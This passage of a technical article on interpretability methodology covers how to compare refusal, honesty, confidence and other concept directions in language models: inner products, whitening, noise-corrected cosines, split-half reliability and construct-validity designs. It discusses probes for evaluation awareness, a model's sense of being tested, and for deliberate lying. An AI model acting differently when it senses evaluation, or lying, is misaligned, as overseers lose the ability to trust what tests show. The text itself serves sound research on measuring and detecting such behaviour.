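The proposition shows only that such an arrangement can exist. It does not show that training produces one. It also requires long vectors, and Proposition 11 limits the strangeness when the vectors are short. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ, then

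cosine of aᵢ and bᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

cosine of aᵢ and aⱼ ≤ εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

and the second bound also applies to the probe vectors. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a feature's two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.99, and the representation vectors of different features have a cosine of at most 0.15. As ε shrinks to 0, these limits go to 1 and 0, which is the tidy picture of one direction per feature and right angles between features.

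The guarantee weakens quickly for longer vectors. With γ = 2 and the same ε, a feature's own vectors may be 76 degrees apart, and the limit for different features is above 1, so that limit rules out nothing. Vectors this long can easily arise. In the two-dimensional refusal example, if we rescale w so that w · m = 1, the product of the lengths of w and m is about 5, so γ must be at least 2.2.

### Angles depend on the inner product

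An inner product is the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice among many, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that a language model's training objective does not single it out. A model predicts the next word y after a text x with

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

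where λ(x) is now the final vector for the text and γ(y) is a vector for the word. Pick any invertible matrix A, and replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. All the dot products between texts and words stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. But the angles between word vectors change. If A stretches the first axis tenfold, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are 11 degrees apart.

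Park, Choe and Veitch therefore looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both switches. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

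To find one, they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still leaves one free number per dimension. They set all of these to 1, which gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This inner product equals the ordinary dot product of the vectors after whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors have the same variance in every direction.

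Whitening can change an angle completely. Return to the refusal example, and suppose that the difference in means for confidence is (5, −0.5), with the same within-class covariance S as for refusal. Whitening with S divides the first coordinate of each difference by 10 and leaves the second alone:

| Vectors compared | Refusal | Confidence | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in means | (5, 0.5) | (5, −0.5) | 0.98 | 11° |
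| Whitened differences in means | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 90° |
| Discriminants | (0.05, 0.5) | (0.05, −0.5) | −0.98 | 169° |

From the same data, one could report that refusal and confidence are nearly the same, unrelated or nearly opposite.

Whitening also removes the disagreement between the two teams. To keep its scores the same, a filter has to transform inversely to the activations, so its first coordinate is multiplied by 10. The refusal discriminant becomes (0.5, 0.5), which equals the whitened difference in means. Park, Choe and Veitch proved a similar result for their causal inner product, under which the vector that reads a concept is the same as the vector that changes it.

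"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, mostly grammatical ones such as singular and plural. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The ordinary dot product did better than expected, but it gave large overlaps between word frequency and many separable concepts. It also missed the overlap between English–French and French–Spanish, which share a language. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still did.

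The near-right angles are weak evidence, because whitening tends to produce them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reran a later paper's code on random words and also tested emotions. After whitening, joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Word vectors from an untrained model showed the same geometry. An inner product that makes all concepts perpendicular would even satisfy the definition of a causal inner product.

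The overlapping directions are more informative than the orthogonal ones. Whitening uses no information about which concepts are related, so the overlap between language pairs that share French was not built in. The steering results are even stronger evidence. When Park, Choe and Veitch steered LLaMA-2 along the male–female direction, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but capitalized "King" did not.

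The theory covers only the model's last step, which produces the next word, but most refusal and honesty directions come from middle layers. Golechha and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with pairs of single words.

### What a cosine comparison must hold fixed

The cosine between a refusal direction and a confidence direction can be evidence about the two constructs only if the directions differ in no other way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should state what kind of object a direction is, how they obtained it, where in the model it comes from and what they claim about it.

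A change of coordinates A turns a steering vector v into Av but a probe w into A⁻ᵀw, so it matters which kind of object each direction is. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so we can compute a cosine between them, but it has no meaning until we choose an inner product. Two probes or two steering vectors can be compared more directly, although their cosine still depends on the inner product, including any whitening.

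The details of the recipe have to match, too. Many researchers stabilise a discriminant by adding a constant to every variance before inverting S. With a constant of 10, the refusal discriminant becomes (5/110, 0.5/11), which is proportional to (1, 1) and lies 39 degrees from both the difference in means and the original discriminant. With a very large constant, it would nearly match the difference in means.

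The two directions should also come from the same layer and token position. In Qwen and gpt-oss, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained discriminants at the end of the system prompt and tested them at other positions, and vice versa. Balanced accuracy across positions was between 0.47 and 0.53, although the method worked well when they trained and tested at the same position.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one set of weights, so its ordinary angles are facts about it. But they say researchers should check whether the angles are stable across training runs before drawing more general conclusions. They add that the problem is worse in some parts of a model than in others. In standard attention, one can apply any invertible matrix to a head's query vectors and compensate in its key vectors without changing the output, so cosines between key vectors are arbitrary.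 This particular change does not affect the residual stream.

Some comparisons do not depend on the coordinates at all. Take the difference in means for refusal and the discriminant for confidence from the example:

(5, 0.5) · (0.05, −0.5) = 0

The confidence score is the same on average whether the model refuses or answers. When confidence itself changes from low to high, the score rises by (5, −0.5) · (0.05, −0.5) = 0.5. These differences, 0 and 0.5, stay the same under any invertible A because the changes to the filter and the pattern cancel. They are also the numbers that matter in Garg and colleagues' framework, which requires a probe to be perpendicular to the representations of other features. They still depend on the prompts, since a different sample would give different means and a different S.

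## How much do sampling and prompt wording move a direction?

Two refusal directions computed from different prompts won't match exactly. Suppose their cosine is about 0.60, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. If the first refusal direction also has a cosine of 0.60 with a confidence direction, the data give no reason to think that refusal and confidence have different directions, even though the angle looks large.

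The cosine between two constructs' directions therefore has to be compared with how well each direction agrees with itself, usually measured as the agreement between estimates from separate halves of the data (split-half agreement). *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) takes a direction for a model's false negatives and one for its false positives, and compares their cosine with each direction's split-half agreement rather than with 1.

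### Correcting a cosine for noise

Write r and c for the differences in means that unlimited data would give, and e and f for the sampling errors:

refusal estimate = r + e

confidence estimate = c + f

If the errors average to zero and are independent, then on average they add nothing to the dot product of the two estimates, which stays at about r · c. But they make both estimates longer. The squared length of the refusal estimate is about |r|² + |e|².

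Two refusal estimates from separate data have a dot product of about |r|², so their cosine, the self-agreement of the refusal direction, is

A_r = |r|² / (|r|² + |e|²)

The same goes for confidence. Dividing r · c by the two lengths then gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(A_r × A_c)

true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(A_r × A_c)

Charles Spearman published this correction for correlations in 1904. The square root of the product of the two self-agreements is also the highest cosine we should expect to observe. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), two measures with self-agreements of 0.80 and 0.90 would agree at only 0.85 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

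Split-half agreement understates the self-agreement of the full estimate, because each half has only half the data. If the halves agree at s, two estimates from the full amount of data would agree at about 2s/(1 + s), which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Say the halves agree at 0.60 for refusal and 0.40 for confidence:

A_r = 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75

A_c = 2 × 0.40 / 1.40 = 0.57

√(0.75 × 0.57) = 0.65

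The observed cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.60/0.65 = 0.92, and the angle shrinks from 53 degrees to 24.

How much data does a stable direction take? Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, worked this out for a difference in means whose noise is equal in all d dimensions. If there are n examples per class and the class means are ρ standard deviations apart, then

split-half agreement ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²))

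Varshney measured ρ between 33 and 61 at different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Directions from the two halves of the prompts agreed at 0.98 to 0.99, within 0.001 of the formula's prediction. But harmful requests are easy to tell from ordinary instructions. A subtler contrast, with a tenth of the largest separation, would give a split-half agreement of 0.61 with the same number of prompts and 0.13 with 25 per class.

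The extraction method also affects how much a direction varies with the sample. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, computed sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Differences in means had higher split-half agreement than logistic regression probes in all 23 combinations of model, language and method of reading the activations that they could compare. For English in one version of Gemma 4, agreement was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for logistic probes. Two logistic probes will therefore often differ a lot just because each is noisy.

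A high cosine can also be evidence of a difference if the self-agreement is higher. Varshney compressed the Qwen model's weights to 4 bits and found a cosine of 0.965 between the refusal directions before and after. The split-half agreement within the compressed model was 0.980 and varied by about 0.005 between splits, so the compression rotated the direction by more than noise would explain. Both directions came from the same prompts and shared much of their noise, which makes the gap more convincing.

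### When the correction fails

Dividing by a self-agreement close to zero can give impossible correlations. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied Spearman's correction to two measures of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. The corrected correlation was beyond ±1 in 70 of 100 image classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both self-agreements are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals.

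The correction also fails when the errors are not independent, because e · f then adds to the dot product. Suppose the researcher computes both directions against the same neutral prompts:

refusal = mean on harmful prompts − mean on neutral prompts

confidence = mean on confident prompts − mean on neutral prompts

The sampling error in the neutral mean enters both directions with the same sign. If the three sets are the same size and there is no real signal, the expected cosine between the directions is still 0.5. Each direction's split-half agreement would be around zero, so the correction would make the estimate worse.

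Related texts can inflate agreement in the same way. Said and colleagues translated their Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then computed new directions. The cosine between the original and back-translated directions was above the noise ceiling in all 15 comparisons. In one, the cosine was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.81, which implies an impossible "true" cosine of 1.09. The inflation can also be small. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, using the same sentences for two models, rather than different sentences for each, raised the agreement between the models' concept geometries by only 0.035.

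Computing the refusal direction from one half of the data and the confidence direction from the other is safer. The two estimates then share no data, and one can compare their cosine directly with the split-half agreements, without the Spearman–Brown step. This works only if the halves don't share topics, speakers or anything else that matters. For this reason, Said and colleagues kept all the messages about a topic in the same half.

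### One concept in 36 wordings

Split-half agreement can't detect a template's influence when every prompt uses that template, because both halves contain it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this influence for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it.

Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a supervised trial, and six that present it as deployment, meaning ordinary use such as a private chat or a request from an app. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each deployment introduction gives 36 pairs, all used with the same tasks. For each pair, the direction is the mean activation with the evaluation introduction minus the mean with the deployment introduction.

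Across ten open models, two directions computed from the same pair of introductions but separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.3749 (an angle of 68 degrees) for two directions computed from different pairs.

The first figure is so high partly because the task text is the same on both sides of the subtraction and nearly cancels. The direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. With another research group's prompts, whose items vary more in form, the direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, and the split-half agreement was 0.93.

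The second figure probably flatters the method, because some of the pairs have one introduction in common. Noël attributes 27.3% of the directions' variance to a part that all the wordings share, 39.9% to the evaluation introduction and 31.5% to the deployment introduction. These shares imply the following cosines:

| What two directions have in common | Number of such partners, out of 35 | Implied cosine |
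|---|---|---|
| The evaluation introduction | 5 | 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 |
| The deployment introduction | 5 | 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59 |
| Neither | 25 | 0.27 |

The weighted average is 0.37, which matches the observed value. So two researchers who chose completely different wordings for evaluation awareness would get directions about 74 degrees apart.

Suppose someone reports a cosine of 0.30 between evaluation awareness and perceived risk, using one independently chosen wording for each. Correcting for the choice of tasks leaves it at 0.30. But if both concepts have a self-agreement of 0.37 across wordings, the corrected cosine is 0.30/0.37 = 0.81, and if their self-agreement is 0.27, it is above 1. The 0.30 is therefore very weak evidence that the two concepts have different directions.

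Averaging over wordings would help. If one wording has a self-agreement of s, the average direction from K independent wordings has

self-agreement = Ks / (1 + (K − 1)s)

Starting from 0.27, it takes about 11 wordings to reach 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90.

Noël's wordings may disagree partly because they describe different things. A benchmark is about getting a score, while a supervised trial is about being watched. Li and Ni offer a useful rule for such cases, which is to average over a choice if the reported result does not name it and to report each option separately if it does. A claim about "evaluation awareness" doesn't name a wording, so it should hold across many wordings, while a narrower claim about "being watched by overseers" needs to hold across fewer.

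Two directions for the same concept can have a low cosine and still have similar effects on a model's output. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight concepts from text and from images in models that generate both. In one model's middle layers, the text and image directions had a cosine of 0.47 for happy–sad and around zero for size and distance. Yet for every concept except left–right, including size and distance, adding the text direction during image generation had over 80% of the image direction's effect in at least one range of layers.

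### How much of the score is about the model?

Researchers also use such directions to score models. Noël took 400 other prompts, each labelled as testing or deployment, and scored each direction by how well it separated the two groups at the best layer. Earlier studies compared such scores between models and disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of evaluation.

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. For example, if several teachers mark every pupil's essays on several topics, one can estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between pupils, how much from some teachers being strict, and how much from teachers ranking the pupils differently. If the teachers disagree about who is best, adding teachers will make the average marks more reliable,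 but adding essay topics won't help much.

Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models under different prompt wordings and on different test prompts. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The score rose with model size under 21 wordings and fell under 15. With one evaluation introduction held fixed, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size was +0.94 or −0.82, depending on which deployment introduction Noël subtracted.

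The generalizability coefficient estimates how reliably a design distinguishes the models, and a conventional target is 0.80. With a single wording, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it to only 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Four models is a small sample for these estimates, and the models' share of the variance was larger in two other families (3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2). In every family, though, the interaction between wording and model accounted for more variance than the model did.

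Even a high score may have little to do with evaluation awareness. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words ranked a testing prompt above a deployment prompt 99% of the time.

Noël therefore built control directions from the prompt pairs of an earlier study, flipping at random which side of each pair counted as positive. Like the label-permuted null for cosines, this keeps the prompts and the procedure but removes the information about the concept. On average, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. They score this high because the two kinds of test prompt differ along many dimensions, and because the procedure picks the best layer and ignores the sign. Noël does not conclude that models lack a representation of being evaluated.

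### Close concepts and close emotions

With enough data, researchers can tell even very similar directions apart. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write about 2 million short stories to illustrate 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. The stories came in matched pairs with the same setup and covered five languages and ten genres. The direction for each pair of opposites is a difference in means over 1,000 stories per side.

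Directions computed from two halves of the stories agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. With only 8 stories per side, they agreed at 0.39 to 0.47 but still classified new stories well.

In Qwen3-8B, the direction closest to warmth–coldness was empathy–indifference, with a cosine of 0.943. Scherbakov and colleagues compared such gaps with the noise, using the sine of the angle between two directions as the distance. A cosine of 0.943 gives a distance of 0.33, while a typical self-agreement of 0.997 for the full set gives 0.08. For every concept in all three models they tested, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the noise. They measured the distance between neighbours across separate halves of the data, so shared stories could not inflate the similarity.

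This noise comes only from the choice of stories. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed a concept's direction separately from each story-writing model's stories, the typical cosine between the two versions was about 0.87, lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy. Warmth and empathy may still be distinct, because changing the story-writing model could move both directions in the same way. Changing the prompt format did tend to move all the directions similarly. A better test would be to compare the warmth direction from one model's stories with the empathy direction from the other's.

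Emotions in speech were much harder to separate. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied the speech model Moshi. Kuli computed a direction for each of four emotions by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings, then compared directions from separate halves of the ten speakers. Between the halves, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, and happy had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Only sad was clearly distinct, with a cosine 0.58 higher with itself than with its nearest neighbour. The emotions were more similar when all the directions came from the same ten speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to the shared voices.

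From Kuli's figures, the self-agreement of the surprise direction is between 0.61 and 0.65, so its corrected cosine with the angry direction is 0.92 to 0.95. Yet a probe trained to tell those two emotions apart was right 88% of the time on new speakers at the same layer. The layer therefore contains information that distinguishes them, but subtracting neutral speech mostly picks up what they share. This may be why an emotion classifier labelled speech that Kuli steered towards surprise as happy more often than surprised.

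The self-agreement in each study covers only what differed between the two estimates:

| Study | What differed | Self-agreement | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney | Prompts | 0.98 to 0.99 | The two source datasets |
| Noël, one wording | Tasks | 0.9995 | Both introductions |
| Noël, different wordings | One or both introductions | 0.37 | The tasks |
| Scherbakov and colleagues, halves | Stories | 0.994 to 0.995 | The writers, genres and languages |
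| Scherbakov and colleagues, by writer | Stories and the model that wrote them | About 0.87 | The description of each concept |
| Kuli | Speakers | 0.60 to 0.65 for angry and happy | The speech corpus |

### Stable directions that track text length

Split-half agreement doesn't show what a direction tracks. Said and colleagues computed a sentiment direction for Yoruba in the model AfroLlama, averaging the activations over all the tokens in each message. At layer 2, its split-half agreement was 0.943. They also computed a text-length direction by comparing longer and shorter messages regardless of sentiment. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.997.

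One possible reason is that many models have a very large activation at the first token. Averaging over a longer text dilutes it more, so even a small difference in length between pleased and annoyed messages could affect the direction more than sentiment does.

An error like this is the same in both halves, so it counts as signal in split-half agreement, and the correction for noise doesn't remove it. A "refusal" direction that tracks length and a direction that tracks confidence could each have a self-agreement near 1, with a cosine near 0 between them. This would show that the two directions differ, but it wouldn't be evidence about refusal.

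Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the cosine with the length direction was 0.15 or more. No layer passed for AfroLlama on Yoruba with averaged activations. Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether their directions depended on the vocabulary of their stories. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with generic nouns such as "thing" and "place", then computed the directions again. Eight of the new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the one for utilitarian reasoning had a cosine of only 0.78, compared with 1.00 when they replaced other words instead.

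## How can one test whether two probes measure different things?

Running both probes on the same inputs and comparing their scores is more informative than checking their stability or the angle between them, neither of which shows what the probes measure. If a refusal probe and a confidence probe measure different things, there should be inputs on which one score changes and the other doesn't.

### From angles to scores

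Suppose w₁ and w₂ are two probes at the same layer, and let S now be the covariance of the activations over all the inputs, not just within one class. The score w₁ · x has variance w₁ᵀSw₁, and the two scores have covariance w₁ᵀSw₂. Therefore

correlation of the scores = w₁ᵀSw₂ / √(w₁ᵀSw₁ × w₂ᵀSw₂)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, this is just the cosine. Otherwise the two can be very different.

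Perpendicular probes can have highly correlated scores. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 19 and 1, the scores from the perpendicular probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a covariance of 19 − 1 = 18 and each have a variance of 19 + 1 = 20, so their correlation is 18/20 = 0.9. The correlation is high because the first coordinate accounts for most of the variance in both scores.

Probes that are not orthogonal can also have uncorrelated scores. If the coordinates have variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of −1, then S = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the covariance of their scores is 1 − 1 = 0. With this S, the second coordinate behaves like the first with its sign flipped, plus uncorrelated noise. The probe (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, which cancels the first and leaves only the noise.

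The score correlation, unlike a cosine, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates A turns S into ASAᵀ, which cancels the change in the probes. Raw cosines can vary a lot even within one model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 for different splits of the same data. They varied because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them.

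Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, under the name "Mahalanobis cosine similarity". They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B to tell true from false statements in several domains, then tested each probe on the other domains. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The score correlation explained 98% of the variance in cross-domain performance, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is partly expected, because each domain's own probe was nearly perfect there, so any probe with similar scores must also do well. But the comparison does show a weakness of the ordinary cosine. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the dimensions the cosine compares hardly affect the scores.

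The correlation between two probes' scores depends on the inputs, so its size on one set of prompts isn't enough to tell whether the probes measure the same construct. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts, and is unsure in 80% of the refusals and 20% of the answers. A perfect refusal probe and a perfect confidence probe, each outputting 0 or 1, would then correlate at −0.6. On prompts where the model is unsure equally often when it refuses and when it answers, the same probes would correlate at 0.

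### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered how to validate a test of something, such as anxiety, that has no single adequate observable criterion. They proposed working out what else the score should and should not be related to if the interpretation were right, and then checking.

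In their example, test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic aspiration. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values, which is as important as the high correlations because it makes academic aspiration an unlikely explanation.

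Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a test can agree too closely with an imperfect criterion. An intelligence test item that correlates at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because intelligence and age are different things. Similarly, if the label "dishonest" means only that the prompt told the model to lie, a probe that matches the labels perfectly may be detecting the instruction rather than dishonesty.

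### A matrix of constructs and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Any score partly reflects the trait and partly the method of measuring it, so they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated each other and took a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. The ratings may mostly have reflected how much classmates liked the child they were rating.

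A probe's method includes both its estimator and its prompts. Suppose we extract directions for refusal, honesty and confidence from two families of prompts (single questions and long agent transcripts), using both the difference in means and logistic regression. This gives 12 probes, which we run at the same layer on one new set of inputs.

The 12 probes have 66 pairwise correlations. The table shows invented values for the six probes from the two least similar methods, which are differences in means from questions (DQ) and logistic regression from transcripts (LT). Each number in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between the scores of two probes built from separate halves of the same data.

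| | Refusal, DQ | Honesty, DQ | Confidence, DQ | Refusal, LT | Honesty, LT | Confidence, LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, DQ | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Honesty, DQ | 0.40 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Confidence, DQ | 0.10 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | |
| Refusal, LT | **0.50** | 0.10 | −0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Honesty, LT | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Confidence, LT | −0.20 | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

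Campbell and Fiske's comparisons are:

1. Different measures of one construct should agree. They do here, at 0.50 for each construct (in bold). This is convergent validity.
2. That agreement should be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by different methods. It is, since the highest of those is 0.30.
3. It should ideally also be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method. Refusal passes, because its highest such correlation is 0.40. Honesty and confidence fail, because they correlate at 0.60 with each other.
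4. The pattern of relationships between constructs should be the same for every choice of methods. It is: honesty and confidence always correlate most, and refusal and confidence least.

Sharing a method raises every correlation between constructs by 0.30. The other six probes can show where this increase comes from. Suppose honesty and confidence correlate at 0.30 when their probes share neither prompts nor estimator, at 0.50 when they share only the prompts, and at 0.40 when they share only the estimator. Shared prompts then add 0.20 and the shared estimator adds 0.10. For example, the directions from transcripts may all pick up some text length.

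The matrix also gives a better estimate of how closely honesty and confidence are related. Correcting their within-method correlation for reliability gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, but this still includes the effect of the shared method. Using only correlations across methods gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which assumes that the two methods have nothing in common.

Honesty and confidence can correlate at 0.60 and still be different constructs, as height and weight are. They might correlate because a model lies mostly when it does not know the answer, or because both depend on how familiar the topic is. If they were one construct, an honesty probe would correlate about as strongly with a confidence probe as with another honesty probe, once we account for differences in method and noise.

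In 1936, three subtests from a test of "social intelligence" correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used a different task. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data do not establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

The matrix can show that a construct is distinct only from the other constructs in it. Campbell and Fiske note that researchers could probably distinguish social poise from aesthetic interests easily, but should also distinguish it from leadership. Likewise, a refusal probe that is unrelated to a French grammar probe might still measure harmfulness.

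Methods also matter in AI evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks' rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

They also found that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on avoiding unnecessary refusals. Two separate traits predicted the models' answers better than one, so they treat refusal and over-refusal as distinguishable. But their one-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship between scores, and they describe reversing the scores only for benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The result may therefore be compatible with a single tendency to refuse.

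Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, applied a similar approach to directions. They extracted directions for six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All the roles answered the same questions, so a lawyer's direction could not simply result from lawyers being asked legal questions. They also computed each role's direction once from questions in its own field and once from questions in other fields. The two versions agreed better with each other than with other roles' directions, and even a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were separable. This test varies the questions but not the estimator, so it covers only part of the matrix.

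### When two constructs always occur together

Two constructs can have the same labels throughout a dataset, as harmfulness and refusal do if a model refuses every harmful request and no others. Statisticians call this aliasing, and more data of the same kind won't help tell the constructs apart.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every combination occurs. For dishonesty and uncertainty, it could look like this:

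| | The model is sure | The model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | It correctly names the capital of France | It gives a guess and presents it as a guess |
| Dishonest | It deliberately names the wrong capital | It gives a guess and presents it as certain |

Partial aliasing can also be misleading. Let T be 1 for a lie and N be 1 when the model is unsure (and 0 otherwise), and suppose that

x = Tu + Nv + noise

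where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. If all four labels are equally common and T and N match in a fraction p of the examples, then with r = 2p − 1 the differences in means are

direction for T = u + rv

direction for N = v + ru

cosine = 2r / (1 + r²)

| Examples in which the labels match | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 |

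The model represents the two constructs in exactly the same way in every row. Only the dataset changes.

A regression on both labels can separate T from N as long as the labels sometimes differ, but it needs more data. The variance of the estimates grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the labels. This factor is 2.8 when 90% of the labels match and 25 when 99% do. Collecting the rare combinations on purpose, such as harmful requests that the model answers, is usually easier. But they may be hard to find, and the prompts that produce them may be odd in other ways.

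Crossing two constructs does not control for other attributes. If the lies are also longer than the honest answers, length is still partly confounded with dishonesty. Crossing ten yes-or-no attributes would take 1,024 combinations, so in practice researchers have to choose the most plausible confounders to cross.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, suggest another option, which is to rewrite each text to remove the construct and keep everything else, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. One can also change only the confounder and check whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

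### Equally accurate probes, unequal sensitivity

Klein used such edits to test a large number of probes. The starting point is the pair of scores T and T + αN, with 0 < α < 1, which both classify T perfectly although only the first ignores N. Klein measures the difference in several ways, and it helps to see what each gives for T + αN:

- **Leakage** is how well the score predicts N among inputs with the same T. Here it predicts N perfectly.
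- **Conflict** is the AUROC for T on inputs where T and N differ. Here it is still perfect, because the positives score 1 and the negatives score α. It would drop to 0 if α were above 1.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is the change in the score when an edit changes only N, divided by the gap between the two classes of T. Here it is α.

Klein tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. In restaurant reviews, the probe should measure the opinion of the service and ignore the opinion of the food. In short biographies, it should distinguish surgeons from nurses and ignore gender. The other two settings use Amazon reviews, where the probe should detect negative sentiment and ignore negation words in one setting and the use of the first person in the other.

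Each setting had 70 ordinary probes per training sample, fitted at seven layers using differences in means, logistic regression and partial least squares regression. Each training sample had 2,000 texts, and the labels for T and N matched in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits, and the language model gpt-oss-120b made the others. Klein kept an edit only if two language-model judges both accepted it. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check whether the edit had changed N.

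The table shows the results for a 90% match. The ranges cover only probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, to within 0.01 AUROC:

| What the probe should measure and ignore | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity in Qwen | Sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, not food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation, not gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
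| Sentiment, not negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, not first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Changing only the opinion of the food moved a "service" score up to 83% of the way to the other class. Control edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms had a typical effect of 0.01 to 0.06.

Accuracy didn't predict which probes were affected. Among competitive probes, its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the four settings. Convergent evidence didn't identify them either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded fully to edits of the service opinion, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, but their response to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

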